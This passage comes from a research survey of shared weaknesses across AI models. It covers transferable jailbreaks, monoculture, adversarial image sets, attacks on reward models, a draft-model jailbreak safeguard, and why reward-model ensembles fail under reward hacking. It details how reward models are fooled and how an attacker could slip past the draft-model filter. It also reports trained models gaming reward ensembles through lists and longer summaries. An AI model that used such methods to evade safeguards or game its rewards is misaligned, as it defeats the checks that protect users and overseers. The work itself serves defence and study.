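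It is less clear that the weaknesses became more *shared*. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals regardless of which model it learns from, and the researchers count a model as defeated even if it complies with the unaltered request. In a third group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered systemic robustness by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. The researchers take the larger fall as a sign of growing shared risk, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because systemic robustness can drop sharply when just one more model becomes breakable, as with model 9 in the example. The digit experiment is stronger evidence of shared weakness because individual robustness stayed almost the same.

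The version of Claude is also uncertain. The abstract and main results name Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, but the introduction and appendix name Opus 4.5. The appendix may partly describe a separate test on models that other developers had trained on text attributed to Opus 4.5, but the main text says that all the Claude experiments used Opus 4.6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The measured falls don't depend on which name is correct, but they can't be reliably attributed to one particular version.

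### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers studied the risks of shared systems before they used attacks to measure those risks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. They showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an attack or other outside shock.

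Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate from the same list, which may contain mistakes, instead of getting an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but hire worse people on average than if both had ranked the candidates themselves.

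The theorem does not apply directly to filters, because they don't compete for messages as firms compete for candidates. But a group of filters can lose the benefit of a second opinion in the same way, as Kohli's nine judges did.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that several common objections to monoculture fail. For example, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This argument does not apply to adversarial attacks, because the number of attacks that succeed is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that relying on one algorithm wastes information, but point out that a shared system could combine several algorithms.

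*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. It divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. This ratio is 6 for filters A and B in the earlier example. For Kohli's nine judges it is about 1,300, mainly because nine independent judges would so rarely all be wrong. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing groups of the same size, but not for comparing a pair with a group of nine.

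They used it to test whether shared training data leads to shared failures. They trained separate models on census and credit records for related tasks, such as predicting whether people had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed on the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups had almost identical error rates. This supports the idea that shared training images contributed to the result for distilled digit classifiers.

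Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models built on the image encoder CLIP had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. In tests on text, models that shared a base and in which only the final layer was trained had more failures in common than models in which the whole network was adjusted. Bommasani and colleagues measured ordinary errors, but a shared base could matter more under attack, when someone is deliberately searching for weaknesses the models share.

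## Using several models to find new weaknesses

Joint failure rates measure how models handle inputs already collected. Defenders can also use several models to search for new inputs. A shared-failure search keeps inputs with known labels that several models get wrong. A disagreement search keeps inputs that the models answer differently, so it finds weaknesses that only some of them have.

In the example of filters A and B, a shared-failure search through the 1,000 attacks would return the 30 that both filters miss. A disagreement search would return the 90 that only one filter misses.

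### Images that several classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for ordinary photographs that image classifiers get wrong. The photographs are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The researchers downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two versions of one network, ResNet-50. They deleted a picture if either version recognised the object in any of ten crops, or gave the right label a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. The researchers then limited how many pictures could share the same misclassification and chose clear pictures by hand, which left 80 dragonflies. The finished collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories.

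Classifiers that had played no part in the filtering also did badly on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, ResNet-152 got 6.1%, a small vision transformer got 19.0% and a larger one got 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on the usual test photographs of the same categories, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% right on ImageNet-A. Many of the errors seem to come from tendencies that the networks share, such as labelling a picture by its background. For example, they often answered "shovel" when a picture contained snow.

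This result was not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when other researchers selected text examples in a similar way, the examples that fooled one language model did not reliably fool even a weaker one.

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used more surrogates and generated their own pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed objects from 113 categories with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. One version of CLIP recognised about 94% to 96% of them, but the researchers kept only those that all four surrogates (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) got wrong. After people checked the pictures, 4,835 remained.

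The human check matters because a shared-failure search collects mislabeled pictures along with real weaknesses. Suppose 1% of 10,000 generated pictures don't show the intended object, and all four surrogates fail on 2% of the rest. The search would keep nearly all of the 100 bad pictures and 198 good ones, so about a third of the collection would be mislabeled.

The researchers applied the same filter to ImageNet photographs to see whether generated pictures expose shared weaknesses as well as real photographs do. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three models they had not used as surrogates.

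| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the surrogates missed | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

Both collections were much harder than ordinary photographs for all three models. The drop for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images in words, is more serious than it looks because they had only two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP had found most likely. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA did no better than that on ImageNet-D. But LLaVA takes in images through a CLIP encoder, so it is not fully independent of the surrogates. ViT-L/16, an ordinary vision transformer, is a more independent test, and its score fell from 68.7% to 9.3%.

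As the researchers increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, the accuracy of unseen models on the collection kept falling, although more slowly after the fourth. As with attacks made on several surrogates, each addition probably removes pictures that depend on one model's quirks.

### How long the weaknesses last

In the one direct test, training on the failures helped little. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. Pre-training on about ten times as much ordinary data raised accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, and some changes of architecture helped even more. Adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly, to 1.7%, so resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to these photographs.

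Generated pictures were more useful as training data. Zhang, Pan and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on generated pictures that the surrogates had classified *correctly*. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Some of that gain may come from learning the generator's style, but accuracy also rose from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

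Newer models may lose a weakness without anyone training them on it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, they wrote questions and kept those that at least one of five current models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models missed. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

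By November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. The researchers had not yet published the questions, so the models probably did not get these scores by training on them. If the original failures were real weaknesses, the leading companies had removed most of them within about six months.

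But many of the original failures may have happened by chance. A question was included in the test if it drew even one wrong answer in 20 tries (five models with four tries each). If every model answered a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries would still be 64%. Later models would score highly on such questions even if they were no better than the original five. ImageNet-D is stricter because it includes only pictures on which all four surrogates failed.

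Some of the remaining weaknesses are consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try. Its average chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries was only slightly higher, at 97.9%, so it missed about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time. Consistent failures are more useful to an attacker than occasional slips because they are predictable.

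Many of the remaining failures are also shared. In groups of questions where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions had only 11 wrong answers in total.

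These models had the necessary skill, since they could solve nearly identical questions. The errors also don't seem to reflect questions that are hard for people in general, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and people did best on the vision questions in the researchers' trials. A defender who tests only one version of a question can easily miss a weakness that most models share.

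### Searching for disagreement

A shared-failure search needs the right answer for every candidate. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, avoided that cost by using other networks as a check. Their search works as follows:

1. Start with an input that all the networks classify the same way, such as a photograph of a car.
2. Choose one network at random.
3. Use the networks' gradients to change the input so that the chosen network's score for "car" falls and the others' scores stay high.
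4. Restrict the change to something realistic, such as making the whole picture darker.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the networks disagree, then save the input and start again with another.

Let F_k(x) be network k's score for the original class, and let j be the chosen network. In step 3, the search tries to increase

Σ F_k(x) − λ₁ · F_j(x) + λ₂ · f_n(x)

where the sum covers every network except j. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron (a single unit inside a network) that no earlier test has activated. Without this term, the search tends to find the same weakness again and again. In three trials on handwritten digits, including it produced more varied images but about 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a search has found.

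Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks, including recognising photographs, steering a car and detecting malicious files. Starting from 2,000 ordinary photographs, their search found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of the three image networks. In one driving scene, a network correctly steered left in the original picture but steered right, towards the guardrail, after the search darkened the picture slightly.

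These results show how the networks in each group differ, but they don't show whether the same inputs would fool a network outside the group. There is some reason to expect that they often wouldn't, because the search looks for inputs between the networks' decision boundaries and rejects changes that fool all of them.

When two models' boundaries are close together, the search has little space in which to find a disagreement. Pei and colleagues measured this by comparing a small digit classifier with slightly different versions of itself. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the search needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616 steps, and with a difference of one image it found nothing in 1,000 steps. Disagreements are therefore hardest to find between the most similar models, which are also the most likely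 to share weaknesses.

### Answers that only one reward model likes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied the same idea to language. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. It trains a language model to write such answers, using a score built from the two reward models:

score = R₁ − λ · R₂, if R₁ > T

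R₁ is the rating from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the rating from the second reward model, and T is the average R₁ for ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer with an R₁ below T gets a large penalty, so the language model first learns to write answers with an R₁ of at least T.

The researchers usually set λ above 1, because searching only for the largest disagreement can turn up good answers. Suppose one answer gets ratings of 5 and 2, and another gets 0.5 and −2, where 0 is average. The first pair is further apart, but both reward models rate that answer above average. With λ = 10, the first answer scores 5 − 20 = −15 and the second scores 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, so the search picks the one that the second reward model rates below average. In a test with simulated preferences, Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard. With equal weights it succeeded 16% of the time,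 and without the threshold T it never succeeded.

Disagreement between reward models indicated a bad answer only when it was large. In the same simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used a third reward model to judge quality. For ordinary answers, disagreement between the first two models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). For answers Adv-RM generated, the correlation was −0.70. The first two models were trained on the same data in a different order, so even closely related models can have weaknesses that they don't share.

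The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the Adv-RM answer higher than an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three kinds of judge.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
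| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human ratings cover only about 50 answers per reward model, but the success rates are far above the 13% to 24% of the two older methods the researchers tried. The judges disagreed most about Llama-Nemotron. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges can overrate the same bad answers, which would understate the attack's success.

Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high ratings to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. The attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to the other reward models, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

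These results don't show that reward models share few weaknesses, because Adv-RM's search penalises any answer that the second reward model scores highly, and so selects against transfer. When the researchers attacked Skywork and Nemotron 340B, the second model was Llama-Nemotron, so low transfer to it was close to guaranteed. The lack of transfer from Llama-Nemotron to the other two is better evidence, because that search used one of the researchers' own reward models as the second model. *Multi-Faceted Attack* did find harmful answers that three reward models all rated above a refusal. Adv-RM would be unlikely to find such answers, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bad answers that every reward model scores highly.

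### Retraining on the examples found

A new input is useful for training only if it has the right label. Pei and colleagues used the majority vote of their three networks as the label. They added 100 images labeled this way to the training data for each of three digit classifiers, which improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or ordinary adversarial images. This gain in accuracy on digits doesn't show whether a second search would find fewer weaknesses.

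The majority can also be wrong. If two of three networks share a weakness and the third doesn't, the vote mislabels the image and counts the correct network as mistaken. Retraining the third network on that image would teach it the other two networks' error. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the automatic labels.

A network known to be sound can be used to check one that may not be. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1s. They searched for images that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to those. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

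Bukharin and colleagues tested their repairs more thoroughly. They added about 1,000 pairs of answers to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an Adv-RM answer marked as worse. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, ran the search again on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

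When a search stops finding weaknesses in a repaired reward model, this shows only that the model resists that search. Using the repaired reward model to train a chat model is a more independent test, because this training also tends to find and exploit flaws in the reward model. With the repaired version, the chat model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse, so the repair delayed the problem but did not remove it. Performance was best with about 1,000 added examples and fell with more, perhaps because the examples were too much alike. The whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

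*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a reward model to find its own errors, so a second reward model is not always necessary. The method starts with a language model that usually gives good answers. At each step, it takes the words the language model is most likely to write next and chooses among them mainly by how low the reward model rates them. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that get high ratings, the method uses a badly behaved language model and favors the words that the reward model rates highly.

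Here an answer's label comes from the kind of language model that wrote it, so the method can find errors that other reward models share. Identifying which errors are shared requires testing those models too. The method also fails if the well-behaved model writes a bad answer, so the researchers had two other language models check the results. Retraining on the errors made reward models more robust on average to four changes in wording, such as misspelling harmful words or adding unnecessary text.

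### Small models as an early warning

Transfer can also help a defender stop an attack in progress. If a jailbreak written for a large chat model also works on a tiny one, the defender can try each prompt on the tiny model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) presents a safeguard of this kind. A small "draft" model with about 125 million parameters writes 20 answers to the incoming prompt. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then judges each answer together with the prompt. If it finds more than 15% of the answers unsafe (at least four of the 20), the safeguard blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. A refusal from the draft model also counts as a warning sign.

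The draft model only has to respond differently to attacks than to ordinary prompts, even if some attacks don't work on it. Many attacks led to at least a few unsafe drafts, whereas ordinary prompts almost never led to any.

Compared with the same classifier reading the prompt alone, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. Nearly all of this benefit came from suffixes made with the method of Zou, Wang and colleagues, for which the average reduction was 57%. For AutoDAN, which gradually rewrites readable prompts, it was 7.7%. The difference matches how well the attacks transferred. Depending on the pair of models, up to 88% of the suffixes also worked on a small model, but AutoDAN's rate was at most 53% and usually below 20%.

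The researchers show most of the absolute detection rates only in a chart, but they report that Llama Guard 2, given only the prompt, caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-70B and missed 28.4%. If the average reduction applied to these attacks, the safeguard would still miss about 21% of them if the reduction is in percentage points, or about 26% if it is relative to the original rate.

The safeguard wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own. A filter that blocks unusual-looking text wrongly blocked 12%. Even 2% can be a lot on a busy service. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, there would be about 20 false alarms for every attack, whether or not the safeguard caught it. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests for help with writing, reasoning and general knowledge, so the rate might be higher for a researcher asking about malware or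 a novelist writing about a crime.

None of the small models was used to create the attacks, so this tests transfer to unseen models. But the main tests used attacks that weren't designed to get around the safeguard. An attacker who knew about it would look for a prompt that makes the large model give harmful help and the draft model write something harmless. This is a disagreement search like the one in Adv-RM, with the draft model in place of the second reward model. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts would be hard to make because the two models split text into tokens differently. Adv-RM's success against three large reward models is a reason for caution, although its task was different.

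A defender could make the attack harder by using several different draft models and not revealing which ones. Replacing them from time to time would also help, because an attacker's prompts might stop working. Each additional draft model would add some delay and probably some false alarms. With one draft model, the safeguard took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to block an attack. Waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

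### Finding a weakness before attackers do

None of these seven papers reports a field study showing that a search with several models found a weakness before attackers used it. Most don't involve attackers. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-D and *Humanity's First Exam* measure ordinary errors, and the searches for flaws in reward models are mainly meant to improve training. Cai and colleagues come closest, because their safeguard acts before the large model answers, but they tested it in a laboratory on attacks made with known methods.

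A company could use records it may already keep to test whether searching with several models gives early warning of attacks. It would note the date its search found each type of weakness, then check later logs for the first real attempt to exploit it. Suppose attackers tried 12 new types of attack over six months, and the search had already found five of them. That early warning would be useful only if a search with one model, run on the same budget, had not found the same five.

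The company should also count all attempted attacks, not just the successful ones. If it fixes a weakness as soon as the search finds it, later attacks of that type will fail, and a list of successful attacks would make a search that worked look useless.

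## Errors that score comparison cannot detect

Suppose three reward models each score an answer 8 out of 10, but the answer deserves a 3. The scores don't differ at all, just as they wouldn't if the answer deserved an 8. A search for disagreement would miss this error, and so would a reviewer who checks only the cases where the scores differ.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no calculation based only on the models' scores can measure an error that all of them share. Their proof treats model j's score as the answer's true quality q plus the model's error e_j. (They also allow each model a fixed offset for each prompt, but this doesn't affect which answer scores highest.) Now add any amount h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

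(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores. The amount h can differ from answer to answer, as long as it averages zero across the possible answers, because the errors do so by definition.

For example, suppose all three models give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 4. At least two explanations fit:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
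|---|---|---|
| Score from every model | 8 | 4 |
| First explanation: true quality (error) | 8 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Second explanation: true quality (error) | 5 (+3) | 7 (−3) |

All three models score the better answer higher under the first explanation, and the worse answer higher under the second. Scoring more answers with the same models would not show which explanation is right. Deciding between them requires a measure of quality from outside this group of models, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

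### The part of the error that averaging keeps

Most errors are only partly shared. Afrin and Shihab therefore split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u_j. If these parts are independent and the J models are equally accurate, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. It depends only on the individual part of the error. Averaging over more models reduces that part but leaves the shared part unchanged. The table compares two groups of four models.

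| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

Individually, the models in both groups are equally accurate. Group 1 has one-ninth as much disagreement as the other group, but the variance of its average error is almost three times as high.

Searching for high scores makes a shared error more harmful. Suppose a system writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The more answers it writes, the more likely it is that all the models greatly overrate one of them, and the search favours such answers. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the chosen answer's average score will exceed its true quality by an expected amount of at most

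√(2v · ln K)

where v is the variance of the average error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors are not normally distributed. With 32 answers, this limit is 2.53 for group 1 and 1.50 for group 2, in units where one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Adding any number of similar models could lower the limit only to 2.50 for group 1, but to 0.83 for group 2. These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement may be smaller.

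Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Averaging the scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. These results come from one task and a weak language model, which solved 3% of the problems on a single try.

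### Using contradictions to prove shared errors

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, even if the right answer is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues used contradictions to prove that some errors are shared. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five collections of true and false claims, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and collection. They defined the joint failure rate as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

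For four of the collections, the researchers could pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. One pair consisted of the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. Because one of the two claims must be false, these 6 shared errors can be detected without labels. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, so only checking the arithmetic would show that they are wrong.

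Gorbett and colleagues proved that the models' answers alone cannot certify more than those 6. If the true and false claims in the 4 hidden pairs changed places, the same answers would be correct. The answers also set an upper limit on the joint failure rate, but it is usually too high to be useful. If the models agree on a single claim in another 80 pairs, the answers cannot rule out that the models are wrong on all 80, so the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

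As the table shows, the percentage of joint failures that contradictions certified depends on how the researchers obtained each model's verdict. Besides the models' yes-or-no answers, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

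| Verdict from | Geometry of Truth (short facts) | BoolQ (questions on a passage) | RTE (inferences from a text) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Model's answer, with fewer yeses | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |
| Logistic probe | 48 | 37 | 39 | 37 |

The models tended to say yes too often, which produced many contradictions. The second row shows the results after the researchers raised the threshold until each model said yes only as often as its mass-mean probe did. Contradictions then revealed far fewer of the joint failures. The probes had trained on both claims in each pair, which also encourages consistent answers. Making a model more consistent can therefore hide its shared errors without removing them.

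A defender could apply the method to safety judges by asking them, in separate queries, whether a message is harmful and whether it is harmless. If two judges answer yes to both questions, they share an error. This conclusion is not guaranteed if "harmful" and "harmless" are not true opposites, which can easily happen when categories are vague.

### Different model families and internal activations

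Choosing models from different families, a common remedy for shared errors, made the errors of Gorbett and colleagues' models less correlated but hardly changed the joint failure rate. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes.

According to the joint-failure formula, only about half of these failures are due to correlated errors. The rest would occur even if the errors were independent, so a moderate fall in correlation prevents few of them.

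The comparison is also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the five families contained only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. Without these two models, the rate with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, mixed pairs still had an advantage of about one point, but it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

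These differences are small compared with the range across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the lowest correlation can also be a poor choice. On BoolQ, that pair had a joint failure rate of 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate. A defender who has labels should therefore measure the joint failure rate of each candidate pair.

Reading activations with mass-mean probes helped more, reducing the joint failure rate from 13.3% for the models' answers to 9.1% with the number of yeses held equal. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without such training.

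The researchers also trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims that both probes had accepted. They measured it by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. With mass-mean probes, the detector averaged 0.82 on the collection used for training but 0.64 on a new one. With logistic probes, the average fell from 0.73 to 0.66. On Geometry of Truth, the tenth of accepted claims that the detector ranked most suspicious contained 78% of the joint failures when it had trained on that collection, and 38% when it had trained on the others. In 67 of 428 tests on new collections with mass-mean probes, the detector did worse than chance, so using it could direct reviewers away from the errors.

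A simpler method ranked the accepted claims by how close the less confident probe was to its threshold. It needed no further labels and reached an AUROC of 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. But claims that both probes accept very confidently go to the bottom of the list, and some of those are wrong too.

None of this contradicts Afrin and Shihab's proof, because activations contain information that scores leave out, and the probes were trained on labelled claims, which are an outside source.

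### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers had run into shared errors earlier, when they combined reward models into ensembles in the hope that disagreement between the models would show where the scores were unreliable. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this on models that compared summaries in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned every member of an ensemble from the same language model, varying the final layer's starting values and the sample of training data.

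Gleave and Irving found that asking people to label the comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most did not improve the models faster than labelling random comparisons, as it should have if disagreement indicated errors. They then used another model's judgements as the correct answers so that they could measure each error exactly. The correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three reward models and only 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the models were too alike because they all came from one base model.

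Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested a remedy for this. They pre-trained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. They then compared ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pre-trained copy. In one test, they used the largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time with separately pre-trained members, 87.3% with members that shared their pre-training and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have shared some of the errors.

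Separate pre-training reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers trained a chat assistant to get high scores from an ensemble, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter news summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to the changed outputs.

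Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved why adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose a training process could produce many reward models, each with its own random errors. As an ensemble of them grows, the model trained on its average score approaches the one that would result from the average of all possible reward models. They proved a limit on the remaining gap that is proportional to 1/√n for n members, so going from five members to 20 halves this limit. A large ensemble approaches ideal training if the overall average is correct, but if the process always overrates long summaries, the ensemble approaches the result of training on that mistake.

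### What outside checks assume

Labelled attacks supply some of the missing information by revealing shared errors directly. They help only if the labels are right and future attacks resemble those in the collection. Gorbett and colleagues' detectors had weak results on new claims, which suggests that future attacks may not resemble the collected ones.

Exact checkers avoid judgement, for example by running a program against a set of tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known result. They are the outside source least likely to share a language model's errors, but they exist for only some tasks, and no test can settle whether a message is harmful. A checker also needs answers that differ in quality. When Afrin and Shihab tried one on programming problems, none of the small language model's programs passed a full set of tests, so they all received the same mark. Their mathematics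 checker worked, but 80 problems were far too few to give a useful guarantee about the reward models' errors. They estimated that such a guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

Human review helps if people don't make the same mistakes as the models. This is doubtful for reward models, which learn from human preferences. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought hurried labellers had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reviewers under the same time pressure would probably approve the copied summaries too. Slower review by people who had not labelled the training data would be a better check.

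#### Two independent quality measures

Reference measures of quality, such as a reward model kept out of the group, have errors of their own. Suppose a measure equals the true quality q plus an error η₁. Subtracting it from the group's average score R leaves the group's error minus the measure's error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, so the group looks worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab correct this with a second measure, which has its own error η₂:

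Cov(R − (q + η₁), R − (q + η₂)) = variance of the group's average error

The covariance measures how much the two differences rise and fall together. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy measure and 0.623 with two.

The correction works only if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the group's errors. Suppose both measures contain the same shared error c as the models in group 1. Then c cancels from both differences, and the estimate falls from the true 0.925 to 0.025, the variance of the individual errors after averaging. The group would look almost free of error even though all its models contain c.

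Models from different families are not necessarily independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral, as reference measures. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can't both be good measures of quality on open-ended prompts. Independence is more plausible when the measures are of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a reward model.

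Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tried to measure how much reference measures share the judges' errors instead of assuming that they don't. The method needs at least two judges and two reference measures, and it assumes that all the judges respond equally to true quality and equally to the shared error. A preliminary test checks for violations of this assumption.

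Both real groups of judges failed the test. One group was three people who rated 431 stories. One of them gave the top mark 62% of the time, and another gave the lowest mark 41% of the time. The other group was six language models from six providers. For the language models, Sunkavalli constructed reference measures whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the models' shared error. Using the method despite the failed test gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 for these correlations. The estimate of 0.89 makes an independent measure look badly compromised, and 1.03 is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

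Passing the test would not prove independence either, because the test can miss an error that affects every judge, such as one caused by badly worded instructions that they all receive.

### Attacks on all the models at once

Comparing models works best when an attacker optimises against only one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that as they trained a language model to score highly on one reward model, different reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers, especially if the reward models had been pre-trained separately. A defender could use this growing disagreement as a sign that the scores were becoming unreliable.

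An attacker who optimises against the whole group can avoid much of the warning from score comparison by looking for inputs that every model gets wrong. The lists and long summaries are the closest example for reward models, although they came from ordinary training rather than a deliberate attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' search for jailbreaks is a more direct example. After distillation, one suffix was nearly always enough to defeat half of six language models.

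Even a modest shared error can have a large effect under strong optimisation. In the standard form of reward training that Monteiro Paes and colleagues analysed, a penalty λ limits how far the trained model can move from the original. With ideal training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is its score. If every reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer by e^(1/λ), which is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. Averaging more reward models with the same error does not change this factor.

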